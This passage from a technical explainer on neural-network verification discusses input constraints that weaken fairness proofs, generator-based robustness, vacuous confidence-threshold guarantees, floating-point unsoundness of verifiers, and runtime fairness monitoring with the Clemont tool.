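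The proof then assumes that every real input satisfies the rule, so it does not cover an applicant who started work at 16. The developer can handle such cases by making the program check each application against the same rule and refer exceptions to a person.

Rules that involve the protected attribute are riskier because they can remove the comparisons that a fairness property depends on. The Adult census data record whether someone is a husband or a wife, and a developer might add the rule that husbands are men and wives are women. Exact-match fairness compares a husband only with a woman whose record is otherwise identical, including the word "husband", and the rule excludes that record. A network could then use the recorded sex directly to predict high incomes for married men and low incomes for married women, and still pass. Without the rule, the solver could return the female husband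 as a counterexample, which would show that the network depends on sex even though such a person may be impossible.

Age causes a similar problem when it is the protected attribute. Under the rule about experience, someone with 30 years of work can be compared only with people aged 48 or over.

### Realistic inputs from a generative model

Nobody can write a list of rules that separates photographs from noise. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a generative model instead, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. They train a separate generator G_c for each handwritten digit c and connect its output to the classifier's input, so that the property ranges over the random numbers z and not over pixels. The classifier is robust if, for every digit c:

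P(class(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ within ε of z) ≥ 1 − δ

A useful classifier can satisfy this because each generator is supposed to draw only one digit, and δ allows a small share of failures.

The definition relies on the generator producing varied and realistic images, and on similar random numbers producing similar images. To test realism, Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people. The participants correctly identified 96 of the digits, and the other four were unreadable or misidentified. All five participants rated 63 of the digits as near-perfect.

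The choice of generator can change the result considerably. Fijalkow and Gupta tested three classifiers trained on the standard MNIST digits, all of which scored above 99.7% on the test set. On images from generators trained on the same digits, the classifiers scored between 98.9% and 99.4%. When the generators' training data also included rotated, sheared and shifted digits, the scores fell to between 92.8% and 93.8%. Two generators trained in the same way on separate sets of digits gave similar results. These findings support the conclusion that a generator's particular training examples matter little, but the kinds of variation in them matter a lot. This is narrower than Fijalkow and Gupta's own conclusion that the choice of generator matters little if it is good enough.

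All these scores measure accuracy. Fijalkow and Gupta did not verify robustness, because estimating the probability to within about one percentage point takes 10,000 samples, each with its own local robustness check. Each check took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so even at one minute each, a single digit would take about a week. They searched for counterexamples instead and found some in less than a minute. Verifiers have become faster since 2019, but they would have to analyse the generator as well as the classifier, and the generators in these experiments had more than 2,500 neurons each.

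A proof of this kind would cover only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a seven with a bar through the stem, the proof leaves out everyone who writes sevens that way. The proof would also leave out most ordinary attacks, because changing individual pixels usually creates an image that the generator cannot produce. The definition is therefore better suited to natural variation, such as the slant of a digit, than to attacks. A generator of loan applicants would raise the question of who gets to choose it, as a population model for group fairness does.

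### Confidence thresholds that no input reaches

A guarantee that covers only predictions with confidence above τ holds for any network whose confidence never exceeds τ. Athavale and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this can make a low-confidence network vacuously safe, but argued that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, because confidence should match accuracy. That is a good reason to train a better network, but it doesn't help a customer tell whether a particular proof covers any predictions.

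Their 2026 tool, TwoSafe, includes a partial check. According to Athavale and colleagues, it checks the centres of the zonotopes it has passed through the network to see whether the required confidence is attainable. A single input that reaches that confidence, called a witness, shows that the guarantee is not empty. The check found witnesses for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance network.

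The ACAS Xu proof for τ = 0.6 involved 168,798 splits, and each split creates two new zonotopes. If TwoSafe checked the centres of all of them, it found more than 300,000 points with confidence below 0.6. A small confident region could still lie between these points, but the guarantee may well cover no inputs. Softmax confidence is also a strange measure for ACAS Xu, which chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Five nearly equal scores give a confidence close to 0.2, even when the advice is sound.

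A solver could look for a witness directly, as in the work on logic-gate networks. This search involves a single run, so it needs only one copy of the network and should usually be easier than the robustness query. For τ = 0.6, the guarantee is vacuous if no input has a margin above ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Under the two-sided condition, a meaningful guarantee needs witnesses for at least two classes. Suppose a network's confidence in "approve" can reach 0.95 but its confidence in "decline" never exceeds 0.6. At τ = 0.8, no two confident inputs can have different classes, so the property holds at any tolerance.

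### Networks that may give nearly everyone the same answer

A proof also means little if the network is close to constant. The table compares a classifier that always gives the most common answer with three of the networks that Athavale and colleagues verified in 2024.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 71% | 70% |
| Law School | 94% | About 95% |
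| Adult | 77% | 76% |

The Law School figure is the share of students in the original study who eventually passed the bar exam, and the records used for the network may differ somewhat.

These accuracies don't prove that the networks are nearly constant. A network that labels 100 of the 1,000 German Credit applicants as bad risks, 55 of them correctly, also has an accuracy of 71%. The counterexamples at low thresholds rule out a constant German Credit network.

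The other two are more suspect because their robustness proofs imply that continuous features have almost no influence. A Law School network that hardly responds to grades and admission-test scores probably predicts that nearly everyone will pass. Athavale and colleagues report that extra layers and neurons did not improve accuracy, so this kind of network may not be able to predict much better from the data. The proofs would still be correct, but they would not show that a useful network can be globally robust, or that the method can verify one that is.

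### Two figures to publish with a proof

Developers could make empty guarantees easy to spot by publishing two figures with every proof that uses a confidence threshold.

The first is the highest confidence the network can reach for each class, with an input that reaches it. This shows whether the guarantee applies to any inputs at all.

The second figure is the share of real, held-out records with confidence above the threshold. VHAGaR's guarantee for rotated digits shows why the first figure is not enough, because some inputs reach the required margin but no image in the dataset does.

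This share should be broken down by decision and by protected group. Suppose a lender tests a network on 1,000 past applicants. The network approves 700 and refuses 300, and 600 of the approvals but only 12 of the refusals exceed the threshold. The lender could truthfully advertise a guarantee that covers 61% of applicants, although it covers only 4% of refused applicants. Computing the share takes one run of the network per record, which is a tiny fraction of the computation the proof needs.

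### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Even if a guarantee covers the right inputs, it may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round the result of nearly every operation. Murray lists Marabou and α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration of the danger in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. For a trained network, they efficiently found inputs that disproved the robustness claims of a supposedly complete verifier.

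Rounding also makes the answer depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 0 in 64-bit arithmetic because the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 and rounds it down. Reordering the sum as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the same input can produce slightly different scores.

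Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the exact network can be unsound for the deployed one. They also built networks that behave differently depending on the hardware and software they run on, and every verifier they tested failed to detect this. A buyer who receives a network and its proof from an untrusted supplier should therefore be cautious.

A Lipschitz certifier issued 24 false certificates for Murray's altered digit classifier. The same kind of change to a network that classifies images of clothing produced 204 false certificates, or 2.5% of those issued for the test images. For unaltered networks using 16-bit numbers, which developers often choose to save memory, certificates failed at distances of up to 0.009, far larger than with 32-bit numbers but still well below the distances that people normally certify.

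Allowing for rounding can also leave a guarantee that covers almost nothing. Assuming exact arithmetic, the verifier GPUPoly proved that the original clothing network was correct and robust on 49.43% of the test images. Its 32-bit analysis proved this for only 0.02%. On the same network, the figure for Murray's certifier fell from 79.54% to 78.47%. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding to each multiplication, and these allowances build up through the layers, while Murray's certifier adds a single allowance to the final margin.

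Some designs largely avoid the problem. Logic-gate networks operate on bits and never round after converting the inputs. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and makes rounding error easier to bound.

### Checking the inputs that do arrive

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) avoids hypothetical inputs by checking only the decisions that a deployed model makes. Its tool, Clemont, stores every input with its decision. When a new input arrives, Clemont searches for earlier inputs within distance ε that got a different decision, and lists any it finds in an alarm. Clemont uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the size of the model doesn't affect its speed.

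Comparing each new input with every stored one works well for small datasets. For longer histories, Clemont can use an index such as a k-d tree, which repeatedly divides the feature space in two so that a search can skip most records. Rebuilding the index after every decision would be slow, so Clemont keeps the newest records in a short list, searches that list directly, and rebuilds the index only when the list is full.

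Another method divides the feature space into cells of width ε. When the tolerance applies to each feature separately, any record within ε of the new input must be in the same cell or an adjacent one, so Clemont needs to check only those cells. A per-feature tolerance also lets several processors search different features in parallel and keep only the records that all of them find.

Each check took less than six milliseconds on the German Credit, Adult and COMPAS data. Gupta and colleagues report times from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision for images with about 150,000 values. They also monitored models with more than 350 million parameters, far larger than the solvers that verify global properties can handle. Networks trained for robustness or fairness had fewer violations than ordinary ones, but most still had some. In the image tests, the researchers deliberately altered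 some of the inputs.

An alarm proves that the model is not globally robust, but Gupta and colleagues show that a run without alarms doesn't prove global robustness. An alarm also comes too late for the first person in the pair, who already has a decision. Some alarms don't indicate a fault, because Clemont has no confidence exemption and unavoidable changes of class at a decision boundary also trigger it.

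A monitor for exact-match fairness may never receive a pair of inputs that reveals discrimination. Suppose applicants have ten unprotected features with four equally likely values each, which gives about a million possible profiles. Among 10,000 applicants, half of them women, only about 24 pairs would consist of a man and a woman with the same profile. If the model discriminates by sex on 1% of profiles, it does so for roughly 100 of these applicants, but the chance that at least one pair reveals it is only about one in five. Real applicants are less evenly spread, so matches would be more common, but people with unusual profiles would still have few or none.

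A better option for a lender that can run its own model is to run each application again with the recorded sex switched and compare the two decisions before sending either. This takes one extra run per application and catches every exact-match violation among actual applicants, while a proof gives the same assurance before the first application arrives.
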